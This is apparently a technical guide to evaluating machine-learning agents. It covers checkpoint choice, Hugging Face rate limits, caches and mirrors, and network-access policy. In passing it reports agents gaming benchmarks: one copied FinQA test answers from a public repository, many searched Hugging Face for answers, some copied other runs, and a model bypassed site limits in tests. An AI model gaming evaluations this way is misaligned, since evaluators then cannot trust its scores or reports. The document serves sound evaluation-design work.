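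Later agents did use such models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the model's own correct solutions and chose among 32 sampled answers by vote, scoring 93.7% on SVAMP. It also beat the APPS record with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Because this agent had far more computing time and a stronger language model than the original agents, its results alone wouldn't show that the checkpoints made the difference. But Foster and colleagues' agent also beat the SVAMP record with a 7-billion-parameter model, using the original hardware and time limit.

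The reply is weaker as an account of what agents will do. MLGym's prompt tells the agent that "plenty" of models are in the cache and that it should be able to download one if it firmly believes a missing model is the problem. AIRA-dojo's debugging prompt has a similar note. Both notes present downloading as a way to fix an error. An agent that loads T5 from the cache and gets 3% on SVAMP has a low score but no error to fix. An evaluator who is happy for agents to use a 7-billion-parameter model should put one in the cache and name it in the instructions.

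Newer checkpoints may have been trained on the test problems. SVAMP, FinQA and APPS all appeared in 2021. Hambardzumyan and colleagues flagged their APPS result because the Qwen coding model had probably been trained on APPS or similar problems, and they suspect the same of the mathematics model on SVAMP. (Their perfect score on FinQA is invalid because the agent copied the answers from the dataset's public repository.) A checkpoint from before 2021 can't have been trained on these datasets, but it also can't do much of the work. No cut-off date gives both a strong model and an uncontaminated test on SVAMP, so an evaluator who wants both needs new problems.

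### Modern checkpoints against old leaderboards

On MLE-bench, the bias instead favors agents. Its leaderboards go back to 2012, and agents can enter those old competitions with checkpoints that no human competitor had.

In the 2014 Billion Word Imputation competition, competitors had to find where a word was missing from a sentence and restore it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that their agent reached the top of the leaderboard with two copies of RoBERTa-large, one trained to find the gap and one to fill it. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in hidden words, so the checkpoint could already do most of the second task. In the 2020 iMet competition, where competitors had to identify attributes of museum objects, the agent reached the 91st percentile with two image models released after the competition had closed. The age of the checkpoints doesn't fully explain either result, though. Other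 agents also had modern checkpoints and made little progress on the missing-word task.

Other competitions don't fit the pattern. A modern text encoder should have helped in a 2019 competition on toxic comments, but the agent averaged only the 8th percentile after 24 hours. In a 2022 competition on matching patent phrases, the human competitors already had DeBERTa-v3-large, but the agent averaged above the 99th percentile.

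The per-competition results give a rough check of whether age matters in general. The table sorts the 30 competitions by the date they opened on Kaggle and averages the agent's percentile after 24 hours in the runs with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its second row covers seven competitions on tabular data, molecules or sensor readings, where pretrained checkpoints are of little use.

| Competitions | Opened before 2020 | Opened in 2020 or later | Gap |
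|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 81.9 (13 competitions) | 63.9 (17) | 18.0 |
| Tables, molecules, sensor readings | 67.2 (3) | 47.5 (4) | 19.7 |
| Images, text, audio and other | 86.3 (10) | 69.0 (13) | 17.4 |

The agent does better on older competitions by 18 points, and the gap is just as wide in the second row, where checkpoints can hardly matter. If newer checkpoints were the main cause, that gap should be much smaller than the one in the third row. The evidence is limited to seven competitions with three runs each, and one of them, a 2022 contest on smartphone positioning where the agent averaged the 5th percentile, has a large effect on the second row. Still, the table gives no reason to attribute the overall pattern to checkpoint age.

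Difficulty is the likelier cause. Later competitions tend to have larger datasets, more awkward metrics and stronger competitors. The missing-word competition had fewer than 100 entries, while the patent competition had about 1,900. People have also had longer to publish write-ups of winning solutions to old competitions, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may remember some of them. To isolate the effect of checkpoints, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the same competition twice, once with checkpoints from before the closing date and once with current ones.

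### The live hub and what the language model knows

The argument for a live hub is that it matches real use. Hambardzumyan and colleagues mention a pragmatic version of this approach, which treats everything public as fair game, including past winning solutions, and asks the agent to improve on the current best. That suits an evaluator who wants to know what agents can now achieve, but it makes results from different dates hard to compare. When Toledo and colleagues reran their best agents with a newer version of AIRA-dojo, the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 47.7% to 55%. The new software is the likely reason, but an evaluator whose harness reads from a live hub can't rule out changes in the hub's contents.

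In practice, an agent with network access chooses from far fewer checkpoints than the hub offers. Unless it searches for models, it can only use checkpoint names that its language model learned in training. Those names can't include checkpoints released after the training data ends. The data also contains little about checkpoints released in the few months before that date, because people had not yet written many tutorials and forum posts about them. The agent is therefore most likely to name older, popular checkpoints.

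GPT-4o, one of the language models in the original AIRS-Bench runs, has training data up to October 2023. Qwen2.5, the model that later beat the SVAMP record, came out in September 2024, so an agent running on GPT-4o might never have requested it, even with perfect access to the hub in 2026. Some open models of similar size came out shortly before GPT-4o's cut-off, such as Mistral 7B in September 2023. Others, including Llama 2, can't be downloaded until the user accepts a licence.

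Newer agents also seem to choose older checkpoints when newer ones exist. Both Qwen2.5 results on SVAMP come from papers published in 2026, although the Qwen3 models came out in 2025. This is only suggestive, because the agents may have used what was already installed or had good reason to prefer a specialised mathematics model.

Older checkpoints are sometimes a good choice. On WinoGrande, an agent running on Gemini 3.0 Pro chose DeBERTa base models and reached 0.904, against a record of 0.854. Encoders from 2021 are still hard to beat for classifying short texts, but a model two years out of date can be a serious handicap for mathematics and code.

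MLE-STAR, an agent that Nam and colleagues presented in 2025, searches the web for models that suit the task, so its choice of checkpoint doesn't depend on the language model's memory. It builds a first solution from what it finds, then refines particular parts of that solution. A good overall score can't show how much the search contributed, because the refinement may account for much of it. Running the same agent with the search switched off would isolate the search's contribution. Web search also undoes any date limit on checkpoints unless the evaluator filters the results, and on Kaggle tasks it may turn up the winning solution along with the model.

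Whether to correct for a language model's ignorance of checkpoints depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The language model is part of the agent, and knowing about good checkpoints is a real ability, so an evaluator who wants to measure the whole agent should not correct for gaps in that knowledge. If the aim is to compare methods, those gaps interfere with the comparison, and the evaluator can easily correct for them by listing the permitted checkpoints in the prompt, with the size, date and purpose of each.

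### Matching checkpoints to the baseline, worked on SVAMP

If an agent's result will be compared with a published record or an old leaderboard, the fairest default is to allow any checkpoint that the baseline's creators could have used. SVAMP shows how to do this and where it gets difficult.

1. **Write down the claim.** "The agent finds better methods than the record holders did" needs matched checkpoints. "An agent can now beat the record" doesn't, and the live hub is fine for it. Suppose the evaluator wants to make the first claim.

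2. **Date the work, not the publication.** The task's files give 2026 as the year of the SVAMP record, because a journal published the paper then. The preprint appeared in April 2024, and GPT-4 itself came out in March 2023. A cut-off at the journal's date would let in almost two years of checkpoints that the record holders didn't have, including Qwen2.5. April 2024 is the better date. For a Kaggle competition, the closing date plays the same role.

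3. **Build the list by hand.** An automatic filter on the hub's own dates will go wrong. Hugging Face began storing creation dates only in March 2022, and every older repository carries that same date. People also upload old models again under new names, and owners can replace the files in an existing repository. The evaluator should take each release date from the model's paper or announcement and store a fixed version of the files.

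4. **Check whether the dates also match the strength.** On SVAMP they don't. GPT-4's weights aren't public, and the open models of April 2024 were weaker. The evaluator could give the agent paid access to GPT-4, or could rerun the record's prompting template on the strongest open checkpoint in the list and use that result as the baseline. Rerunning the template is cheaper and puts both sides on the same model.

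5. **Use the same test problems.** AIRS-Bench scores SVAMP on 300 problems. No whole number of correct answers out of 300 rounds to 94.2% (282 gives 94.0% and 283 gives 94.3%). The record holders therefore probably used a different set, perhaps all 1,000 problems in the dataset, or averaged several runs. The rerun in step 4 fixes this too.

6. **Look for contamination.** Every checkpoint strong enough to be useful here is newer than SVAMP. The evaluator can change the numbers and names in the test problems and see whether each permitted model's accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the model remembers the originals, and it should come off the list.

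7. **Tell the agent what it may load.** Otherwise the language model's memory will shorten the list again.

8. **Run the agent and the template on current checkpoints as well.** This costs a second set of runs, but it measures the effect of checkpoint age instead of leaving readers to guess.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Checkpoints allowed | Record's template | Agent | Agent's lead |
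|---|---|---|---|
| Up to April 2024 | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Current | 94% | 95% | 1 point |

The agent gains 11 points from newer checkpoints, far more than its lead over the template in either row. An evaluator with only the agent's 95% and the published 94.2% would have learned almost nothing about the agent's methods. The claim in step 1 depends on the 4-point lead, which is 12 problems out of 300, so an evaluator would need several seeds and preferably more problems to make it convincing.

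Even then the match is incomplete, because a language model trained in 2026 was trained on text about prompting and training methods invented after April 2024. Restricting the checkpoints does not remove that knowledge. The evaluator can compare the agent's final method with the literature up to the cut-off and report if the winning idea came later.

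## Handling rate limits and failed downloads

A list of permitted checkpoints is fair only if every run can load every checkpoint on it. When many runs download at once, a model hub starts rejecting requests, and which runs are affected depends on timing rather than on the agents.

### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face divides requests into three classes and limits each separately. File requests are the ones a loading library sends to check or download a checkpoint's files. API requests include searches for models and datasets, and page requests are ordinary web browsing. The count for each class resets every five minutes.

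| Plan | File requests per 5 minutes | API requests per 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No account (per internet address) | 3,000 | 500 |
| Free account | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| PRO account | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| Team (each member) | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Enterprise (each member) | 50,000 | 6,000 |

These figures date from September 2025, and Hugging Face warns that the first two rows may change. Each member of a paying organization has a separate quota. The machines in a computing cluster often reach the internet through a single address, so all their anonymous runs may share one allowance of 3,000.

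A program identifies its account by sending an access token. Hugging Face says a missing token is the most common reason for refused requests, and a paid plan doesn't help if the token never reaches the agent's program. The user in *Getting 429 Too Many Request* upgraded to PRO and switched accounts, but requests were still refused. An unofficial reply suggests that the user's parallel workers weren't sending the token, or that the hub also counts requests by IP address. The first explanation seems likelier, since the documentation mentions addresses only for anonymous traffic. A user in *How does the hub handles http error 429?* reports that the hub applies a shared limit to whole ranges of IPv6 addresses. If that is right, strangers in the same range could use up an evaluator's anonymous quota.

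### When runs begin to fail

The load on the quota is

file requests per window = runs × loads per hour × requests per load / 12

because an hour has twelve windows. The number of requests per load varies the most. In Hugging Face's *Fix RequestCounter to make it more future-proof*, the tests for an older version of its loading library expect one request for a cached model and one for its tokenizer, the part that splits text into units. That makes two for the pair. For a checkpoint outside the cache, the library asks about each file and then downloads it, so a large model in 25 files needs about 50 requests. The library version matters too. A release note, Hugging Face's *Avoid HTTP 429 on downloads + fix missing arguments in download API*, credits the removal of one redundant call with ending refusals on a very large dataset of small files.

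Suppose that each run loads a large uncached checkpoint 12 times an hour, at 50 requests per load. Suppose also that the loads are evenly spread, the sandbox discards downloaded files after each program, and the library doesn't retry. Each run then sends 50 requests per five-minute window, so 100 runs send 5,000. If the runs are anonymous, they use up their 3,000 requests in three minutes, and every load that starts in the remaining two minutes fails. The table gives the approximate share of failed loads for other cases.

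| Parallel runs | No account | One free account | One PRO account | One Team member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 85% | 75% | 40% | 0% |

With the checkpoint in the cache, 100 runs would send only 200 requests per window and none would fail. But real loads are less evenly spread. If 100 runs start together and each downloads two smaller checkpoints in its first five minutes, at 20 requests per checkpoint, they send 4,000 requests. That exceeds the anonymous limit even if the runs send almost nothing for the rest of the day. Agents that search the hub for models may hit the lower API limit first. If 100 anonymous runs each make six searches, they send 600 requests, which exceeds the quota of 500.

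An agent's score can depend on how many other runs share its connection. Two laboratories could test the same agent with the same GPU and time limit and get different results because one launched all its runs at once. If an evaluator tests two agents at the same time on one connection, the agent that tries more programs can use up the quota and lower the other's score. Runs with different seeds also tend to fail together if they run at the same time, so the spread in their scores will understate the uncertainty.

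Other work on the same account can also cause the hub to refuse a download. The hub refused a model load by the user nishadsinghi on the same day it had limited that user's upload of a large dataset (*Too many requests for URL*). A reply in the thread said the two were very probably connected.

### What a refusal does to a run

The direct loss of time is usually small. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to predict the output of agents' programs, reports that failing programs usually crash within seconds. If the download library waits and retries, as Hugging Face's has done since version 1.2.0, a single five-minute wait takes up about 0.3% of a 24-hour run. But waiting doesn't help much if demand stays above the quota. The 200 anonymous runs in the table would complete only three in ten of their planned loads, even if they waited and retried.

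The agent's response to a failed download can waste far more time than the failure itself. The sensible response to a rate limit is to run the same program again a few minutes later, but AIRA-dojo's debugging prompt tells the agent to change the code. The harness allows up to ten attempts or 12 hours (half the run) to debug one program, whichever limit comes first. If each attempt takes a minute or two, one will probably fall in a new rate-limit window and succeed. The agent may then conclude that its last edit fixed the problem.

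An agent can also give up on a good idea because of technical failures. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) reports that its agent mistook temporary infrastructure faults for failed training and abandoned viable candidates. The developers changed the retry procedure to distinguish the two. In a case from *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), an agent spent two hours on missing packages, mismatched data shapes and timeouts, then replaced its planned architecture with a simplified one, which also timed out. Neither case involved a rate limit, but a refused download leaves an agent with a similar choice. On a text task, it may use a smaller cached model or train one from scratch, and either could lower its score much more than losing a few minutes would.

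If a task requires one particular model, a failed download can end the run. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) includes a case study of an agent that had no Hugging Face credentials and couldn't download the specified model. The agent therefore couldn't measure a baseline, train or export anything, although its engineering tests passed. In a new session, the evaluators supplied a token, and the agent checked that it could reach the exact version of the model before downloading it.

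None of these works measures how often a refusal changes an agent's final model. The overall crash rate is unlikely to show this effect, because agents' programs often crash for other reasons. Of the 497,056 programs that Ko and colleagues used for training, 52.3% crashed, even after they had removed failures caused by the network or the harness.

### The AIRA-dojo rerun

To avoid rate-limit errors, Toledo and colleagues cached models that their greedy agent's solutions used. They also made the file system faster and set the agent's language model, OpenAI's o3, to high reasoning effort. When they then reran the agent on MLE-bench Lite, its medal rate rose from 47.7% to 55.0%. They used 20 seeds per competition, so the gain of 7.3 points is about 32 extra medals in 440 runs. They mention the file system and the cache only as examples of infrastructure work, so they may have changed other things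 too.

The paper's main result is an 8.1-point gain in medal rate, from 39.6% to 47.7%. Toledo and colleagues credit this gain to better search and better operators (the steps that draft, debug and improve programs). The rerun added almost as much, but the evidence for the 8.1-point gain is stronger because they compared agents within the same harness. In one comparison, with DeepSeek R1 as the language model, they changed only the operators, and the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%.

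The rerun suggests that reasoning effort and infrastructure together can matter about as much as a better search method. It doesn't establish that caching mattered much. High reasoning effort alone could account for the whole gain, or the cache and the file system could account for most of it.

The old logs could narrow this down without new runs. If only 3% of the original runs had a download refused, avoiding refusals could have raised the medal rate by at most 3 percentage points, since a run can win only one medal. The cache might still have helped by saving download time. Results for each competition would also help, because MLE-bench Lite includes a few tabular competitions where pretrained checkpoints matter little, and gains there would probably have another cause. A direct test would repeat the rerun with only the cache removed, which would take 440 runs of 24 hours, or 10,560 GPU-hours.

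### Limits on the language model's own interface

An agent also sends requests to its language model, often through a provider's service that has its own rate limits. Toledo and colleagues found that these services slowed down as more agents ran, and concluded that reliable scaling requires hosting the model oneself. They chose DeepSeek R1 partly because they could run it on their own servers, and ran fewer o3 agents in parallel to stay within the limits. The R1 agents still depended on an outside service because they used GPT-4o to read each program's output.

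Rate limits can affect which language models an evaluator tests and how well they do. An agent that makes 500 calls and waits an extra 20 seconds for each loses almost three hours of a 24-hour run. An agent on a self-hosted model could use that time to try more programs.

A refused call can also enter the results as if it were the agent's decision. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language models run the companies in a simulated supply chain. One model exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and 8 of its 288 calls failed. The simulation recorded each failure as an order for zero units and as a broken rule. These failures stopped once the software kept within the limit. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also describes how an evaluation can count a rate-limit error as a wrong answer if the agent fails silently.

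An early draft by Amar blamed failed calls for the model's odd results in the games with a supply disruption, but those games contained no failed calls. In a rerun with the same seeds, one measure of how much orders fluctuated changed 17-fold. An evaluator who finds rate-limit errors in the logs shouldn't assume that they caused a surprising score.

### How a cache shifts the advantage

Lupidi and colleagues cached checkpoints for AIRS-Bench partly to reduce the effect of Hugging Face's rate limits. Cached models load quickly and reliably, while any other model still needs a download that may fail. This difference can affect an agent even if the agent never considers it. A greedy scaffold may spend hours refining a program built on a mediocre cached model while a program that uses a better model is stuck in debugging, so which agents benefit can depend on which models are cached.

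Toledo and colleagues filled their cache with models that earlier solutions had used. This avoids downloads efficiently but favors agents that choose the same models as earlier agents. An agent built on a newer language model that tends to choose recent checkpoints would have to download more of them. The evaluator can avoid this problem by caching every permitted checkpoint. If agents may also use the live hub, the evaluator can at least record how often each agent requests a model outside the cache and how often those requests succeed.

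Software still has some contact with the hub when a model is cached, unless offline mode is on. The user nishadsinghi could load a local copy of the model with one library, but vLLM, a program for running language models, crashed.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Downloads of the models it contains | Makes those models the cheap choice |
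| Full mirror | Downloads of every model the agents may use | Storage and upkeep |
| Staggered starts | Bursts when runs begin | Demand that stays above the quota |
| Separate credentials | Runs using up each other's quota | Accounts may differ in the models they can open |
| Pausing the clock | Time lost to waiting | Changes the agent has already made to its plan |

A mirror is a local server that answers requests in place of the hub. Copying all of Hugging Face is impractical, so a "full" mirror has to mean one that holds every checkpoint on the permitted list. For a live hub, the mirror can instead download a file when a run first requests it and keep a copy for later runs. This treats models more equally than a small cache does, although the first run to request a model still has to wait for the download.

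Staggering the runs takes almost no effort. Starting 100 runs over an hour means about eight starts per rate-limit window instead of 100. But the hub will have changed slightly by the time the last runs start, and staggering can't help if average demand exceeds the limit.

Separate credentials work best on a paid organization plan, where each member has a full quota. Twenty Team members could together send 400,000 file requests per window. A token can also unlock licence-restricted models, so every account must have accepted the same licences. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives its agents a Hugging Face key so that they have the same resources as a human researcher. The evaluator should test each key with a download before timing starts.

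Pausing the clock during a download wait is difficult because the download library waits inside the agent's own program, so the wait looks like slow code to the harness. The GPU may also be training another model during the pause, which would give the agent extra computing time. Pausing also doesn't help if the agent has already abandoned the model it was trying to download.

If a refusal has damaged a run, the evaluator may have to repeat it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) requires runs that hit a usage limit to restart from a fresh copy of the project after the limit resets, and doesn't count the interrupted attempt. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adopted a similar rule after its first run had counted 30 episodes with connection errors as failures. It also treats any episode that loses contact with the robot's vision service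 as inconclusive, whatever the outcome. Evaluators of machine-learning agents should likewise treat all affected runs the same way regardless of score, because repeating only those with bad scores would raise the average.

An agent shouldn't get a second attempt because of a failure it caused. *InfraBench* (2026) retries failures that occur during setup, but once scoring begins, it counts any damage the agent causes against the agent. By that standard, an agent whose own faulty loop sends thousands of requests should keep its score, while the other runs that share its account should be rerun.

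For an evaluation with a fixed list of checkpoints, the best solution is to store them all locally so that it doesn't need the hub. *ReplicationBench* (2025) does this with its datasets, "to reduce uninteresting technical hurdles". Tanaka's *Avoid HF Hub access in CPU unit test setup* also avoids the hub. Tests for DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, were failing with rate-limit errors before they reached the code under test, so Tanaka replaced the download with a tiny model built on the spot. An evaluation that needs the live hub should combine a mirror with working tokens and staggered starts.

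### What to look for in the logs

Hugging Face's billing page displays request counts only for the last five minutes, so the harness has to keep its own record. The most useful entries are:

- **Refusals and waits.** The log should give the time, run and file for each 429 error. The example in Hugging Face's *Smarter Rate Limit Handling* reads "Retry after 55 seconds (0/2500 requests remaining in current 300s window)". The quota in the message helps to identify the plan. A figure of 3,000 on a file download means that the hub treated the run as anonymous, so the token probably didn't arrive.
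- **Other download errors.** The programs collected by Ko and colleagues also produced errors named HTTPError, URLError and RepositoryNotFoundError. The last often means that the agent got a model's name wrong, which is its own mistake.
- **Changes of model.** The log should include the checkpoint the agent first requested and the one in its final solution. A switch straight after a download error suggests a retreat.
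- **Debugging after a refusal.** The number of attempts and the time they took show how much of the run went on a fault outside the code.
- **Library version.** Agents in AIRA-dojo can install packages, so one run may wait and retry where another crashes.

Comparing the scores of runs with and without refusals can mislead, because an agent that tries more programs will get more refusals and may also find better solutions. A better test is to run the same agent on the same tasks twice, first with a few runs at a time and then with hundreds. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the shared connection or hardware is affecting the results, and the log of refusals can help identify which.

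## Setting and enforcing network access

A mirror can supply the permitted checkpoints, but the evaluator also has to decide what else the agent can access. Many benchmarks use public data, so an agent that can download a checkpoint can often also download the test answers or a write-up of a winning solution.

### From sealed to open

The strictest policy blocks all network access except to the agent's own language model. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep a software project's user documentation up to date. The agent gets the project's files and a trigger, such as a code change, and either edits the documentation or decides that it needs no edit. It works in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) that can connect only to the model provider. Because the code changes and the documentation people wrote for them are public, an agent with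 internet access could look up the answer instead of working it out.

An evaluation can keep agents offline and still give them literature to read. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) keeps agents offline on twelve problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, but supplies a folder of selected papers and notes for eight of them. It compares each agent's score with the scores of two reference solutions, one that uses no scientific knowledge and one that reproduces a published method. Open web access would weaken that comparison because an agent could look up the method. The test answers stay outside the agent's environment, and the grader reads them after the run.

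AIRA-dojo is more permissive, allowing internet access so that agents can download software packages and checkpoints. This suits model-building, where a missing library can prevent an agent from trying a good idea, but a limit to those uses is hard to enforce because the sites that host packages and checkpoints also host much other material.

*ResearchGym* filters the web instead. It takes five papers from 2025 conferences, removes the main method from each paper's code, and has the agent try to beat the remaining baselines. It cuts off the agent's web search at October 2024 and blocks 160 web addresses, so the agent can read the background literature with less risk of finding the removed method. Three of the five papers come from ICLR, which posts submissions online the autumn before it meets, so a cut-off at the start of 2025 would have been too late.

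*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not restrict internet access. Its agents receive a scientific paper with its code and data, and have to write a follow-up paper in a direction proposed by one of the original authors. Lee and colleagues argue that searching online is essential to research. They also had the original authors confirm that they knew of no published work on any of the 15 follow-up directions, so agents should not be able to find an answer online.

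That second condition may not last, because Lee and colleagues have published the agents' papers and records of their work, which a later agent with the same open access could find. An evaluator who reruns such a benchmark should at least block the benchmark's own pages.

The best guide to choosing a network access policy seems to be whether the answers are already public. Many of the AIRS-Bench datasets are public, for instance, so open access is hard to defend there if the score should measure ideation. Safety can be a separate reason to restrict access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unwanted actions by its model on real websites, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations.

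### Why hub access is hard to grant in part

An evaluator might want to let an agent download checkpoints but block access to test answers. Hugging Face hosts both the models that an agent legitimately needs and many benchmark datasets with their test labels.

The usual filter is a proxy, a program that passes on requests to permitted sites and refuses the rest. When the agent's program opens an encrypted connection, the proxy can normally read the site's name but not the page or file requested. If the proxy allows access to Hugging Face, it therefore allows access to the site's models, datasets and search function alike.

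A proxy that decrypts the traffic can inspect more of each request, so it can block any address in the hub's dataset section. Test data can still get through, because a model's repository can hold any kind of file, including a copy of a dataset, and its description may quote test examples. Decryption also requires the evaluator to install the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine. Some programs will reject that certificate, which causes download errors that have nothing to do with the agent.

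When an evaluation permits only a fixed list of checkpoints, it's easier to copy those files to a mirror inside a sealed network than to filter out everything else. Hugging Face's loading library can take the hub's address from a setting, so an agent's ordinary code works with the mirror unchanged. If agents may use the live hub, a mirror that fetches models on request can block all dataset requests and log the name of every model. These measures don't reveal whether a recently uploaded model was trained on the test set.

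Blocking all of Hugging Face is simple only when agents don't need it. The MiroMind Team (2025) disabled access to it in the search and page-reading tools of MiroThinker, an agent that answers questions by searching the web, so that the agent couldn't look up benchmark answers there. The same block would keep a model-building agent from getting its checkpoints. A block inside a search tool also covers only that tool, so an agent that can run its own programs, as any model-building agent can, needs a block at the network level.

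A connection permitted for one purpose can also give an agent access to other material. Agents often install packages from code-hosting sites such as GitHub, which also hold datasets and past solutions. Some model providers offer a web search that runs on their own servers, so an agent whose container can reach only the provider may still receive search results. The evaluator has to switch that feature off separately.

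### How often agents find answers, and what it does to scores

Liu and colleagues audited an earlier, unsealed version of DoGBench. In 31% of runs, the agent retrieved the pull request (the proposed change to the project) from which they had built the task, even though they had masked the project's identity. An agent can retrieve a pull request without copying from it, so this figure measures exposure rather than cheating, but it is high enough that scores from the unsealed version would have been hard to interpret.

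In a further 6% of runs, agents copied other agents' earlier work because they shared a host. An internet block wouldn't have prevented this. In a model-building evaluation, a shared, writable cache creates the same risk, since one run could leave a fine-tuned checkpoint for the next run to find. The evaluator should make the cache read-only and give each run a fresh container.

Liu and colleagues found no confirmed copying after they sealed the benchmark. Their software flagged some documentation as too similar to the human version, but they reviewed each alert and judged it false. This suggests the seal worked, although a check for similar wording could miss a careful paraphrase.

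The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine language models on nine benchmarks. Log inspection, aided by a language model and covering four of the benchmarks, found that many agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face to get the answer instead of solving the task. Those four benchmarks cover reproducing papers, web research, scientific coding and airline customer service, so the finding doesn't show how often a model-building agent would do the same.

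Fewer studies have measured the effect on scores. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, another web-searching agent, on six sets of mostly medical questions, with web search on and off. They also used a language model to detect when a retrieved page revealed the answer. The last column below comes from their counts.

| Question set | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Gain (points) | Questions with a leaked answer |
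|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |

Leaked answers can't explain most of the larger gains. On MedXpertQA, the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of questions, so the leaks that Wang and colleagues detected added less than one point to the 12.2-point gain.

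Leaks matter more on MedMCQA, an old set that many websites have copied. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right. If it would otherwise have matched its no-search average of 72.5% on them, the leaks added 0.243 × 22.4 = 5.4 points. A better comparison may be the questions where its search turned up a benchmark-related site but no leaked text. It scored 84.4% on those, which would make the effect about 2.5 points. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

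Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on the full set (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions where its searches turned up no benchmark-related site (20.8%). The estimate is shaky because 4% of 149 questions is about six, and only three had a leaked answer. In the same comparison on MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without such sites.

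Switching search off removes useful pages along with the leaks, so these figures don't measure the effect of blocking only the hub. They may also understate the danger for agents that build models, because such an agent can find a whole test set in a single file, while a question-answering agent usually finds leaked answers one at a time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent got a perfect score on FinQA by finding the test set this way. An average over many tasks might hardly change even if leaks made a few of its scores worthless.

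An evaluator could measure the hub's effect directly by running the same agent with only a mirror and then with the mirror and the open hub. With 20 seeds on each of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, each condition has 440 runs, and the standard error of the difference in medal rate is at most

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 440) = 0.034

or 3.4 points. A difference of less than about 7 points could therefore be chance. A larger one might come from better checkpoints on the open hub or from leaked answers, and the evaluator would need the download logs to tell which.

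### Rules, defaults and blocks

A description such as "agents had no internet access" can mean three different things.

| Restriction | What happens when the agent's code requests a forbidden file | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | The download works | Audit every run for violations |
| A software default | The library raises an error until the agent changes the setting | Record which runs changed it |
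| An enforced block | The connection fails, whatever the agent does in its own environment | Test that the block holds |

In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues turned offline mode on by default but told agents how to turn it off, so an agent that did so was following its instructions. The score therefore depends partly on how an agent interprets a note in the prompt. Two agents equally skilled at building models could end up with very different checkpoints if one turned offline mode off and the other assumed it had to use only what was in the cache.

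Offline mode affects only Hugging Face's libraries and does not stop a program from downloading files by other means. The libraries read the setting when a program first loads them, so an agent that turns it off later in the same program gets the same error and may wrongly conclude that it has no network access.

1GC-7RC bans downloads through a rule in the prompt. After each run, Kampa and colleagues audit the agent's output, snapshots of its files and its tool-call record. They disqualify a run if the agent used the internet, opened the locked evaluation script or got around the time limit.

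This approach is practical because commercial coding agents need a connection to their provider anyway, and a rule takes no network engineering. It also shows whether an agent obeys instructions, which a complete block would hide. But the audit can find only violations that appear in the logs and snapshots, and the evaluator has to decide how disqualified runs affect the average. Excluding them means that an agent that sometimes cheats is judged only on its honest runs, while counting them as zero mixes obedience with skill. Kampa and colleagues report the share of runs with a valid score next to the average, so readers can at least see how many runs are missing.

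An agent can also break a no-internet rule by accident, because loading a cached model normally still sends a request to the hub. An evaluator who relies on such a rule should also turn on offline mode, so that any remaining traffic to the hub is more likely to be deliberate.

For most sealed evaluations, the best arrangement combines a network block, offline mode, and a prompt that states what the agent can reach. The block enforces the policy, offline mode makes a missing model produce a quick, clear error, and the prompt helps keep the agent from spending hours on a download that can't succeed. AIRA-dojo's debugging note, which explains how to go online, would have to come out of the prompt. The proxy should also refuse forbidden requests at once, because if it silently ignores them, each attempt can hang until it times out, and retries multiply the delay.

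### Checking that the policy held

Before the clock starts, a short test program should run in the agent's container under the agent's account. It should load one permitted checkpoint, then fail to fetch a small dataset from the hub, a page from a code-hosting site and a page from an unrelated address. Testing only the failures would miss a block that also cuts off the mirror. The test should precede every run because one misconfigured machine among hundreds is enough to spoil some of the results.

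It's much harder to establish afterwards which runs had a connection. In a review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its transcripts but missed a set of runs that had internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanning for signs of access such as public IP addresses. A log kept by the proxy or the mirror shows this directly and doesn't depend on what the agent printed. The mirror's log is more useful because it records file names as well as sites.

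If agents can search the web, the evaluator also has to check the results for leaked answers. Wang and colleagues use three tests that would work in other evaluations. They compare the addresses in search results with a list of dataset hosts and benchmark names. They measure the longest stretch of text that a retrieved page shares with the question, as a fraction of the question's length. They also have a language model judge whether the page gives the answer. On one question set, this judge caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, 94.85% of its alarms were correct. Its alarms are therefore reliable, but it may miss about one leak in six.

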